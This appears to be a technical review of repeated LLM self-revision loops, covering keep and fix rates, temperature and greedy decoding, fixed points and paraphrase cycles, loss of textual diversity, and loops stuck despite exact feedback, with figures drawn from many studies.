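Compared with asking the question again, "Are you sure?" raised the fix rate by 3 points but the loss rate by 14. The limit on accuracy with this prompt is below the model's starting accuracy, so the formula predicts that more rounds will make the answers worse. In the team's 2025 study, the same model's accuracy on GSM8K did fall towards its predicted limit with an "Are you sure?" prompt.

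Changing the prompt usually raised one rate but lowered the other. Training could raise both. On BoolQ, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on ordinary question-and-answer examples had a keep rate of 75.8 percent and a fix rate of 42.8 percent. A version fine-tuned on examples of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones had rates of 83.7 and 57.8 percent. The formula gives ceilings of 64 and 78 percent, respectively.

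The most direct evidence on temperature comes from the CommonsenseQA experiment by Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues. Their counts of the answers GPT-3.5 changed give approximate rates at T = 0 and T = 1.

| | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Fix rate | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| Fix rate ÷ loss rate | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ceiling if the rates stayed constant | 77% | 61% |

The fix rate roughly doubled, but the loss rate more than quadrupled. On these figures, the higher temperature fails the ratio test. But the evidence is weak, because only 23 of GPT-3.5's answers switched between right and wrong at T = 0. The difference between the two ratios is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The first answers were also sampled at a different temperature, so the two sets of rates come from somewhat different drafts.

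Tsui compared T = 0 and T = 0.6 but did not measure the loss rate, so the comparison cannot show which temperature has the higher ceiling.

Some models are poor at fixing answers even with help. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports recovery and retention rates (the fix and keep rates), averaged over 10 runs of revision with correct outside guidance. Two models fixed only about 17 percent of their wrong answers, while random guessing would have fixed 33 percent. They kept about 98 and 99.9 percent of their right answers. Because the two models rarely spoil a right answer, their accuracy ceilings are high, but their accuracy would approach those ceilings slowly.

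### Why greedy decoding breaks the recursion

The recursion assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being fixed in every round. Under greedy decoding, this assumption fails if the prompt contains only the task and the latest draft. Each draft then has only one possible revision, provided the arithmetic is repeatable. If the model returns a wrong draft unchanged, every later round has the same prompt and produces the same wrong draft.

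In the first example, which has 100 questions, the first round fixed 8 of the 40 wrong answers. If every answer that did not switch between right and wrong came back word for word, the other 32 would have no chance of being fixed, although the recursion still gives each of them a 20 percent chance. The 54 answers that stayed right would not change either. Only the 14 answers that switched could still change, and if they did not, accuracy would stay at 62 percent instead of approaching 66.7 percent.

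The starting accuracy also matters much more in a greedy loop. In the recursion, it has no effect on the final accuracy, because answers can always switch between right and wrong. But a greedy loop that returns every draft unchanged keeps the accuracy of its first drafts. The 77 percent ceiling calculated for GPT-3.5 at T = 0 is therefore not a forecast of a long greedy loop's accuracy.

Real greedy loops are often less rigid than this example. A revision can repeat the same wrong answer in different words, which gives the next round a new prompt and another chance to fix it.

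If a round leaves a draft unchanged, sampling can still produce a different revision in the next round. But the chance of this may be tiny when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, so the fix rate can still vary between questions.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Yang and colleagues first derive the recursion for a single question with its own keep and fix rates. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same model for each question. Using one pair of rates for a whole dataset adds an assumption, because the easier errors tend to get fixed first, leaving the harder ones.

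Suppose the model always gets 20 of the 100 questions wrong. On the other 80, it starts with 60 right answers, a keep rate of 0.90, and a fix rate of 0.40. Across all 100 questions, the first round keeps 90 percent of the right answers and fixes 20 percent of the wrong ones. From these rates, the recursion predicts a ceiling of 66.7 percent. The real ceiling is 64 percent, because accuracy settles at 80 percent on the 80 questions the model can get right and stays at zero on the remaining 20.

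After five rounds, accuracy in this example is 63.9 percent, while the recursion predicts 65.5. The overall fix rate falls only from 20 to about 18 percent, because the loop keeps changing correct answers to easy questions into wrong ones, which it can fix again later. Both the gap in accuracy and the fall in the fix rate would be hard to see on a graph. The recursion's close fit in Yang and colleagues' five-round tests, and the nearly constant rates they found for Llama3-8B-Instruct, therefore do not rule out large differences between questions.

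Reitich measured the error that pooling can cause. In one experiment, Mistral solved arithmetic problems of five complexity levels after reading a solution by Llama 3.2. When the mixture of levels stayed the same, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points. When all the new problems came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

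Reitich then added a second step, in which another model checked Mistral's answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Multiplying the two steps' rates, pooled across all problem types, overestimated final accuracy on pairs of linear equations by 12 points. With separate rates for each type, the error was under 2 points. All these steps used deterministic decoding, so the errors came from differences between problems, not sampling.

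The errors that remain after a round of revision can be especially hard for a strong model to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that DeepSeek corrected about 20 percent of its errors in the first round and almost none after that, while GPT-3.5 and Claude had corrected 68 and 61 percent of theirs by the third round. At a constant rate of 20 percent per round, DeepSeek would have corrected about 49 percent of its errors by then. A possible explanation for the difference is that calculation mistakes, which are fairly easy to fix on a second look, made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but 22 percent of DeepSeek's.

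### Loops that keep their history

Yang and colleagues put only the latest answer in the prompt, so they can treat the rates as independent of the round. In a loop like Self-Refine, the revision prompt also contains the earlier drafts and critiques, so two identical drafts can have different chances of improvement depending on what came before them. Under greedy decoding, a draft that repeats once does not have to keep repeating, because the prompt has grown.

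Extra text in the prompt can change the rates considerably. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. With the same decoding settings, it broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. Because that material came from another model, the effect of a loop's own history could be smaller.

In *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied loops that kept the whole dialogue. They ran five or ten rounds on tasks such as removing toxic language and avoiding social stereotypes. Performance levelled off in every task, often after one round for multiple-choice questions and later for free text. The model's uncertainty about its answers also generally fell over the rounds. If the model becomes less likely to change any answer, its keep rate should rise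 and its fix rate should fall. Accuracy could then level off because the answers have stopped changing, rather than because gains and losses balance. The study did not vary the temperature or include reasoning tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation for other loops.

### Measured transitions in RefineBench

A reasoning model's results show how much the rates can change from one round to the next. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer satisfied them. The models wrote a first answer and could then revise it up to four times, or stop early if they found nothing left to improve.

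The models ran at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.9, and the judge at temperature 0. For DeepSeek-R1, the reported transitions match the scores for individual checklist items, not whole problems. The table gives the transitions as shares of all items, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Revision | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Keep rate | Fix rate |
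|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 53.3% | 94% | 3% |
| Second | 25.0% | 19.1% | 8.1% | 47.8% | 57% | 14% |

In the third and fourth revisions, no more than about 4 percent of items changed in either direction. With the rates from the first revision, the recursion predicts that 41 percent of items will be right at the end, but 34.5 percent were. Nearly all of the fall happened in the second revision.

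The fix rate rose more than fivefold in that revision, but the loss rate rose more than sevenfold, so the extra changes worsened the ratio of fixes to losses. The sampling settings were the same throughout, so a change in temperature cannot explain the jump. Judge errors are also an unlikely explanation. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human experts on 90 percent of items in a separate check, but it recorded changes in only 4 percent of items in the first revision and 27 percent in the second.

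Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70 percent less reasoning after its first answer and used more of it to check whether the existing answer was good enough. This change does not fully explain the losses, because the reasoning was already much shorter in the first revision, when the model kept nearly all of its correct answers. The option to stop may help explain why so little changed in the last two revisions.

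Telling the model what to fix had a far larger effect. When the prompt listed the checklist items the previous answer had failed, the share of problems on which DeepSeek-R1 satisfied every item rose from 8.1 to 91.4 percent by the fifth answer. Without that list, the share went from 8.1 to 7.9 percent.

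## Whether repeated revision settles, and on what

A loop's accuracy can level off while its drafts keep changing, so the only way to tell whether the loop has settled is to compare the drafts. This matters most for writing, because an essay has no right answer to check against and an editor needs to know when another round would only swap one wording for another.

When a greedy loop is repeatable and its prompt contains only fixed instructions and the latest draft, each round is a function F that turns one draft into the next, so dₜ₊₁ = F(dₜ). A limit on length makes the number of possible texts finite, so a loop that runs long enough must return to an earlier draft and then repeat the same sequence indefinitely. That sequence is either a single draft, called a fixed point, where F(d) = d, or a cycle of several drafts. The argument gives no useful limit on how long this takes, because the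 number of possible texts is enormous.

With sampling, a draft that comes back unchanged in one round can still change in the next. If the chance of no change in each round is q, the draft lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average before it changes. That is 10 rounds if q = 0.9 and 100 if q = 0.99.

### Scientific abstracts at two temperatures

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off, revise 50 abstracts from the machine learning conference ICML 2025. It revised each abstract ten successive times in one run at the default temperature and in another at temperature 0. Each round was a single request to improve the current abstract, with no separate critique. Both runs used the same prompt, so the comparison isolates temperature well, but one run per setting cannot show whether repeated runs would end at the same text.

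They measured change by normalised edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one draft into the other, divided by the length of the longer draft. Turning "We begin with a prologue." into "We start with a prologue." takes five substitutions in 25 characters, a distance of 0.20. The measure ignores meaning, so deleting "not" from a 1,500-character abstract could reverse its main claim but give a distance of less than 0.003.

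| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Mean rounds until that happened | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |
| Mean distance in the last round | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

Wu and colleagues count an abstract as having reached an exact fixed point the first time it comes back unchanged. Of the 50 sampled abstracts, 47 reached one, but only 28 came back unchanged in the last round. The other 19 had come back unchanged in an earlier round and then changed again. The share that ever reaches a fixed point is a weak test of whether a sampled loop settles, because a draft with a 56 percent chance of coming back unchanged in each round has a 91 percent chance of doing so at least once in three rounds.

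At temperature 0, four abstracts also changed in the last round after an earlier round had left them unchanged, probably because of the numerical variation that affects greedy decoding on hosted models.

The late changes were small, with an average edit distance of a little over 0.01 among the sampled abstracts that changed in the last round. Wu and colleagues therefore also use a looser test, which an abstract passes when its edit distance stays below 0.02 and its word count changes by less than 3 percent for two rounds in a row. Every abstract passed, after an average of 2.42 rounds at the default temperature and 1.38 at temperature 0. Wu and colleagues suggest using the same test to decide when to stop revising.

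They also fitted a curve to the average change in each round at the default temperature:

Δₜ = 0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Δₜ is the distance between draft t and draft t + 1, so Δ₀ is the size of the change made by the first revision.

| Revision | t | Distance on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.0655 |
| Second | 1 | 0.0302 |
| Third | 2 | 0.0162 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.0107 |

The part of the distance above 0.0070 shrinks by about 60 percent each round. On this curve, the first four revisions account for almost three quarters of the editing in ten rounds. The constant 0.0070 is a floor because sampling keeps producing small edits after substantive revision ends. The average distance in the last round was 0.0055, below that floor, so the edits may still have been shrinking.

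The curve accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the averages, but individual abstracts may not have settled smoothly. The averages could follow the same kind of curve if every abstract stopped changing abruptly, but at different times.

The prompt made a fixed point likely, because its instructions were to keep any sentence that was already optimal, revise only for a genuine improvement and avoid swapping synonyms. Results were much the same for fifteen abstracts from ICML 2020, before language models were in wide use. All fifteen reached a fixed point at temperature 0, after 3.00 rounds on average.

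None of this shows which temperature gives the better abstract. Wu and colleagues checked quality on only ten trajectories, all at temperature 0, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. It chose the tenth revision over both the original and the first revision every time. The average conciseness score rose from 3.9 for the original to 4.2 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth, a surprisingly large late gain for texts that had almost stopped changing. Wu and colleagues conclude that temperature affects the small fluctuations around a settled text and not the direction of revision. Testing this would require comparing the final texts from the two settings, and they don't report that comparison.

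### Paraphrases that alternate

When a loop's instructions require new wording in every round, the model cannot leave the draft unchanged, but it can go back to the wording of two rounds ago, which is a valid paraphrase of the current draft. If the prompt contains only the latest draft, the model cannot see that it is repeating earlier wording.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. In one example, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a safeguard that stops the majority from "dominating the minority". In the next round it called the filibuster a protection against "overpowering the minority", and in the round after that it went back to calling it a safeguard and using the word "dominating".

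Their score for this pattern is 1 minus the average edit distance between each draft and the draft two rounds earlier, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1.

| Model | Score on English sentences |
|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |

A direct paraphrase typically differs from its source by a distance of 0.68. Drafts two rounds apart that differed by that much would score 0.32, so even Llama3-70B's drafts repeated earlier ones a good deal. A perfect two-round cycle would score 1, but so would a fixed point, where the draft never changes. Wang and colleagues found that in every model, drafts were closer to those from two rounds earlier than to those immediately before them, which indicates a cycle.

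They also followed the models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about a text. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Over the rounds, the perplexity of each new draft given the previous one fell to a low, steady level. For GPT-4o-mini on longer texts, that level was about 1.19, or an average probability of 84 percent per token. The reverse perplexity, which measures how easily the model could recover the previous draft from the new one, started high and fell to nearly the same level. It is not surprising that the model alternates between drafts once it can produce either one from the other about equally easily.

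Wang and colleagues generated several candidate paraphrases in each round and measured their diversity with the Vendi score, which is 1 when all the candidates are identical. The score fell along with the perplexity. A loop can therefore produce many different candidates in its first round and very few by its tenth, at the same temperature.

Other tasks showed the same pattern as paraphrasing. On paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplifying and 0.87 for translating back and forth between English and Chinese. When the prompt also contained the previous draft and required a revision different from both drafts, the loop settled into a three-step cycle instead. With either prompt, the model seems to have returned to the most recent wording allowed.

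### Does a higher temperature break the cycle?

Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. Drafts differed more from one another at the higher settings, but the two-step cycle remained. Temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. They conclude that randomness alone does not stop the loop from cycling.

But their standard procedure removed much of the randomness that the temperature had added. In each round they generated ten candidates and passed on the one with the highest probability. If the model's most probable revision has a 30 percent chance of coming up in one draw, its chance of appearing at least once in ten independent draws is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. Whenever it appears, the procedure selects it.

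| Chance of the favourite revision in one draw | Chance that the loop keeps it after ten draws |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this objection. They compared keeping the most probable candidate, the least probable one and one chosen at random. The last two methods both reduced the cycling, but keeping the least probable candidate made the drafts lose much more of their original meaning. They recommend random choice, which amounts to ordinary sampling with one draw. Their result on temperature is therefore best read as applying to loops that sample several candidates and then keep the most probable one.

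*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because each round passed a single output to the next. The study started from 150 sentences in each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) and compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.7 and top-p = 0.9. Greedy runs usually reached a fixed point or short cycle within a few rounds. Sampled runs produced many more distinct sentences in 50 rounds, with all four models and all three collections.

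They then ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds with sampling.

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distinct sentences in the first 50 rounds | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Mean distinct sentences in all 500 rounds | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Runs with a new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Runs with at most three distinct sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

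Sampling therefore kept most runs out of a closed cycle, but they still repeated many sentences. For film scripts, new sentences appeared in about 48 percent of the first 50 rounds and 18 percent of the rest. Geng and colleagues estimated that a typical run returns to a core of about ten sentences in roughly 60 to 75 percent of rounds.

These figures count exact repeats, whereas Wang and colleagues measured resemblance. A run could alternate between two families of wording without ever repeating a sentence, and it would then count as varied by the first measure but cyclic by the second. Ordinary sampling clearly prevents most exact cycles. It is less certain how much sampling weakens the looser alternation, because Wang and colleagues show the effect of random choice only in graphs.

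The same temperature can also affect models very differently. Starting from "We begin with a prologue.", Qwen2.5-7B was still alternating between "begin" and "start" after 50 sampled rounds. Llama-3.1-8B drifted from the same sentence to a long one about background information and a solid foundation.

Top-p may explain why Qwen never deviated. With p = 0.9, the software discards every alternative to a token whose probability is at least 90 percent. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 first, a token with only one alternative reaches that level when its probability at T = 1 is at least 82 percent. At a temperature of 1.5, it would need 96 percent. If every token reaches the 90 percent level, the text has only one possible revision, even with sampling on. Wang and colleagues also used a top-p of 0.9 by default, so the cutoff may have removed some of the randomness from their experiment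 too. Neither team tested this explanation.

Revision can fall into a cycle even without the selection rule or a low temperature. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite make 300 successive changes to short programs at T = 1.0, accepting every valid result. In 71 percent of 150 runs, the model visited fewer than 100 distinct programs. One run spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two. An older method that replaces random parts of a program, without a language model, visited about 270 programs per run, so the programming language allowed plenty of variety.

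The narrowing was stronger in the programs' structure, which Gurkan and colleagues measured by ignoring details such as whether an instruction turned left or right. The median run visited about 10 structures, compared with 143 for the random method. They did not vary the temperature, so the experiment shows only that T = 1.0 does not guarantee variety. They cite a study by Hintze and colleagues that varied it in a loop that alternated between images and their descriptions. Across 700 runs at seven temperatures, the images ended up in just 12 visual motifs.

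The number of different programs visited in a run depended heavily on the model. With the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as 6, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited as many as 301 without repeating any. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models both with and without reasoning, and both were more varied with reasoning. They ran each combination of model and prompt only once, but the gap between 6 and 301 is unlikely to be chance.

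### Small changes to the text between rounds

Randomness can also come from outside the model, through changes to the draft before it goes back into the prompt. Such changes can be useful even when variety isn't the aim. According to the 2026 paper *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, a group of drafts that looks stable in an undisturbed run may be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt template. If the loop returns to the same drafts after a disturbance, the case for a real attractor is stronger.

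Wang and colleagues randomly edited 5 percent of the text after each paraphrase, in three different ways.

| Edit | Two-step score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Insert or delete words | 0.66 |
| Swap words | 0.62 |

Replacing words with synonyms barely disturbed the cycle, while changing word order disturbed it most. If the distances were measured with the edits included, some of the drop may come from the edits themselves, because two drafts with separate random edits cannot match exactly. That would not easily explain why the three kinds of edit had different effects, since each affected the same share of the text.

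The ranking suggests another reason temperature had so little effect. Wang and colleagues observed that after the first paraphrase, the models mainly replaced words and phrases with synonyms. A moderate rise in temperature may mostly change which synonym the model picks, because changing the sentence structure requires an unlikely word early in the sentence and then a continuation that fits it. If so, the higher temperature adds the kind of variation that disturbs the cycle least.

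### Randomness from the prompt

In each round, Wang and colleagues randomly chose one of four prompts they had written, which asked the model to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text. The two-step cycle persisted, as it did when they alternated among four models.

The four prompts are nearly equivalent instructions, so a draft that suits one probably suits the others. Geng and colleagues found a modest benefit from alternating between prompts while sampling. The number of distinct sentences rose, but some sentences still recurred.

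Prompts that ask for different amounts of change can have a much larger effect. Gurkan and colleagues tried 50 phrasings of their instruction, all at T = 1.0, and ran four of them 30 times each from the same program. With "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", the model visited 269 distinct programs on average. With "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", it visited 52, nearly all of which shared one or two structures. Some prompts that looked alike gave very different results, so the effect was hard to predict from the wording. Each run used a single prompt throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what drawing the wording at random would add.

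Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early critique-and-revise loop for training a model to avoid harmful answers. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, then criticises and revises its answer four times. Each time, the program randomly draws one of 16 written principles to guide the critique and revision. Under one principle, for example, the model might have to identify anything unethical or illegal in its answer and then remove it.

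The loop also sampled everything at T = 1, so two runs on the same prompt could differ in both their instructions and their wording. If the principles are drawn independently, four revisions allow 65,536 sequences of principles, and about two thirds of runs use four different ones. The actual variety is much smaller, since many of the 16 principles are similar and address harm in general terms.

The paper is inconsistent about how this affected diversity. One caption states that using more principles made the revised answers more diverse. The main text says only that the researchers expected this effect and did not study it quantitatively, so it remains an impression. They did measure harmlessness, using a separate model to score the answers, and the number of principles made no significant difference. Random principles therefore did not seem to make the answers more harmful.

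Anthropic wanted the revised answers to be diverse because they were training data, and a later stage of training works better when the model produces many kinds of answer. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The benefit of later revisions was less obvious to a reader, although the scoring model still gave them higher scores.

### Whether revised texts become more alike

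Writers may care more about whether revision makes everyone's drafts sound the same than about whether one draft settles. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 computer science papers, all published before the release of ChatGPT. Across their datasets and models, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. The content changed much less, with 87 percent of the revised texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to their originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

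That drop in variety came from a single revision. Most of the editing of Wu and colleagues' abstracts happened in the first few rounds. If the same pattern holds here, much of the loss of variety may also happen early, though more rounds could add to it.

Newer models also make large changes when they revise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares the word frequencies of essays before and after revision, using a divergence that is 0 when the frequencies are identical. Revisions by people scored around 0.2 to 0.3, while many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. All three models in the comparison used more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns than human editors. Large changes in the same direction probably make texts more alike, though a large change alone doesn't.

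Ideas can converge as well as style. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote an idea and then refined it with a model. The refined ideas were less diverse than the initial ones both when the model led the work and when it offered suggestions. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports more duplicates when a model refined every research idea in a pool than when it refined a selected subset. Choosing a varied subset first kept the model from refining several versions of the same idea.

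Critique can make repeated runs from the same starting point diverge. In an experiment in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), models proposed scientific hypotheses for four problems. Without critique, a model judge found the same underlying explanation in every rerun. With one round of critique, it found different explanations in 58 to 76 percent of comparisons between reruns, and later rounds added little. Two other versions of the judge gave similar results.

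This fits with the finding that revision pulls different people's writing, which starts out varied, towards a common style. The hypotheses started out the same, so revision could not make them more alike, but a sampled critique could make them differ. A developer who wants variety from a loop should therefore check how varied the first drafts are before adding rounds.

None of these measurements compares revision at different temperatures. The nearest evidence is about generating new ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 ideas from GPT-4o into categories at each of two temperatures. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and the number of category combinations from 89 to 97. At 2.0, the output was often too garbled to sort.

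## When the loop keeps returning to a failed draft

A draft that stops changing may be finished, but if it still breaks the rules of its task, the loop is stuck and further rounds are wasted. More randomness seems like an obvious remedy, because a sampled loop can move past a draft that a greedy loop keeps returning.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. A program checked each draft and listed every remaining fault, such as twelve words too many or a missing name. The model then revised the draft with all earlier drafts and fault reports in the prompt. The loop stopped when a draft passed or after eight revisions. Because the feedback was always correct and complete, any failure came from the way the model revised.

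### Success with perfect feedback

The tasks came in three kinds, with 480 of each.

- Exact length: the text must have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and usually contain three to five particular words or phrases.
- Lexical: particular words must appear, stand at given positions or end given sentences. Most of these tasks also fix the number of words or sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

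Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models, 12 on their own machines and seven through hosted services. The average success rate across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 percent.

The table shows results for six of the models on the exact-length tasks. The last column gives the share of revisions that repeated an earlier draft word for word, counting only the first four revisions of drafts that had not yet passed.

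| Model | First draft passes | Passed by revision 2 | Passed by revision 4 | Passed by revision 8 | Early repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1.0% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
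| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 70.9% |

The two strongest models almost always passed in the end after failing at first, so they rarely get stuck on tasks like these. Avoiding repetition is not enough to pass, however. Granite seldom returned an earlier draft, but it passed even fewer tasks than Qwen3 14B, which repeated itself constantly.

Llama 3.1 8B and three other local models revised the same starting drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Llama finished between 42.5 and 77.1 percentage points ahead of the others, and because the drafts were shared, better first drafts do not explain the gaps.

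One reason loops get stuck is that models sometimes leave a draft's length unchanged when asked to change it. In a simpler experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked models to make fixed drafts between 1 and 50 words longer or shorter. Qwen3 30B-A3B left the word count unchanged in 59.5 percent of tests, compared with 5.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model responds to "remove ten words" with a text of the same length, it will get the same complaint in the next round.

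### Exact repeats among the failures

Most failed trajectories contained at least one exact repeat of a draft (84.8 percent on exact-length tasks, 78.7 percent on lexical tasks and 90.2 percent on compositional tasks). Jiang and colleagues counted a failure as a fixed point if its last three drafts were identical, and as a cycle if it ended with the same sequence of two, three or four drafts twice in a row.

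| How the failed trajectory behaved | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at a fixed point | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Ended in a cycle | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Repeated a draft in some other way | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Never repeated a draft | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| Number of failures | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |

These figures mostly describe greedy loops. All 12 local models used greedy decoding, and they account for about 88 percent of the exact-length failures, 80 percent of the lexical ones and 96 percent of the compositional ones. A sampled loop might repeat much less, but we can't tell from the table.

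The hosted models do not isolate the effect of sampling. Jiang and colleagues do not report their sampling settings. Claude Opus 5 probably sampled, because Anthropic accepts only the default temperature for its recent models, but it is also far stronger than any of the local models. Its low rate of repetition could come from sampling or from its greater strength.

The prompt grew in every round, so greedy decoding did not make this repetition inevitable. Among the local models, which all used greedy decoding, the early repeat rate on exact-length tasks ranged from 2.4 to 70.9 percent. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, though sampling might also have an effect.

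### Repetition as a warning sign

Jiang and colleagues then asked whether repetition predicts later failure. They took the 6,274 exact-length trajectories that had not passed after four revisions and looked at the next four revisions. They used an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an event in one group by its odds in another. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p).

The odds of later success were 0.047 times as high when the fraction of repeated drafts was 1 as when it was 0 (95 percent confidence interval 0.017 to 0.130). For example, if a trajectory without repeats has a 30 percent chance of passing in the next four revisions, its odds are 0.43. The odds for a trajectory with a repeat fraction of 1 would then be 0.02, or a chance of about 2 percent.

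The estimate adjusts for the current length error, missing phrases, earlier progress, the model and several other factors, but it is still only an association. A task that is especially hard for the model can cause both the repetition and the failure. So can a strong tendency toward one wording, which the estimate does not adjust for. In either case, forcing the model to write something new might barely improve its chances.

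The analysis also provides little evidence about the strongest models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash together had only seven trajectories with repeats.

A developer can still use repetition as a signal to stop or try something else. Comparing a new draft with the old ones takes almost no compute, and an exact match after four failed revisions is a bad sign whether or not the repetition is causing the failures.

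### A small test with sampling

One check in the study did use sampling. Three local models attempted the same 60 exact-length tasks, first with greedy decoding and then with three random seeds.

| Model | Greedy | Sampled, average of three seeds | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 83.9% | 81.7–86.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.7% | 38.9% | 33.3–46.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.3% | 13.3% | 11.7–15.0% |

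Jiang and colleagues do not report the temperature. This is a serious gap, since sampling at T = 0.2 and at T = 1 would be very different tests.

Each of the 60 tasks counts for 1.7 percentage points. Compared with greedy decoding, sampling solved an average of a third of a task more for Llama, 1.3 tasks more for Gemma and three fewer for Qwen. The standard error of a single run is about 5 or 6 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain or loss of that size. Gemma solved between 20 and 28 tasks, depending on the seed.

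The test is evidence against a large benefit from sampling, at least at this one setting. Qwen3 14B's greedy loop repeated very often, so if repetition had been its main obstacle, it should have gained the most from sampling, but its final success was slightly lower. The test measured only final success, so it is unclear whether sampling reduced Qwen's repetition at all.

A loop can keep returning the same failed draft even when sampling is random. Suppose a draft has 130 tokens and the model copies each one with a probability of 0.999 at T = 1. Sampling then returns the whole draft unchanged 88 percent of the time. If each token has only one alternative, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the copying probability to 0.990 and the chance of an exact repeat to about 27 percent. But many of the new drafts would differ from the old one by only a word or two, and replacing a word with a synonym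 doesn't fix a draft that is the wrong length.

Rewording the feedback report affected Llama more than sampling did. With greedy decoding, a more structured version of the report lowered Llama's success rate from 83.3 to 65.0 percent on the same tasks.

### Removing the history

Jiang and colleagues also tried to break the repetition by changing the prompt. They took exact-length trajectories that had returned to an earlier draft at the third revision or later, and continued each one in two ways: with the whole dialogue, or with only the task, the current draft and the current report (the reset). The decoding settings, including temperature, and the number of remaining revisions were the same in both, so the comparison isolates the effect of the history.

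The experiment used 83 drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, all too long, and 120 by GLM-4 9B, all too short. The table gives the effect of the reset in percentage points.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft differs from all earlier ones | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit changes the length in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduces the length error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
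| Loop later returns to an old draft | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| Loop eventually passes | +10.8 | +5.0 |

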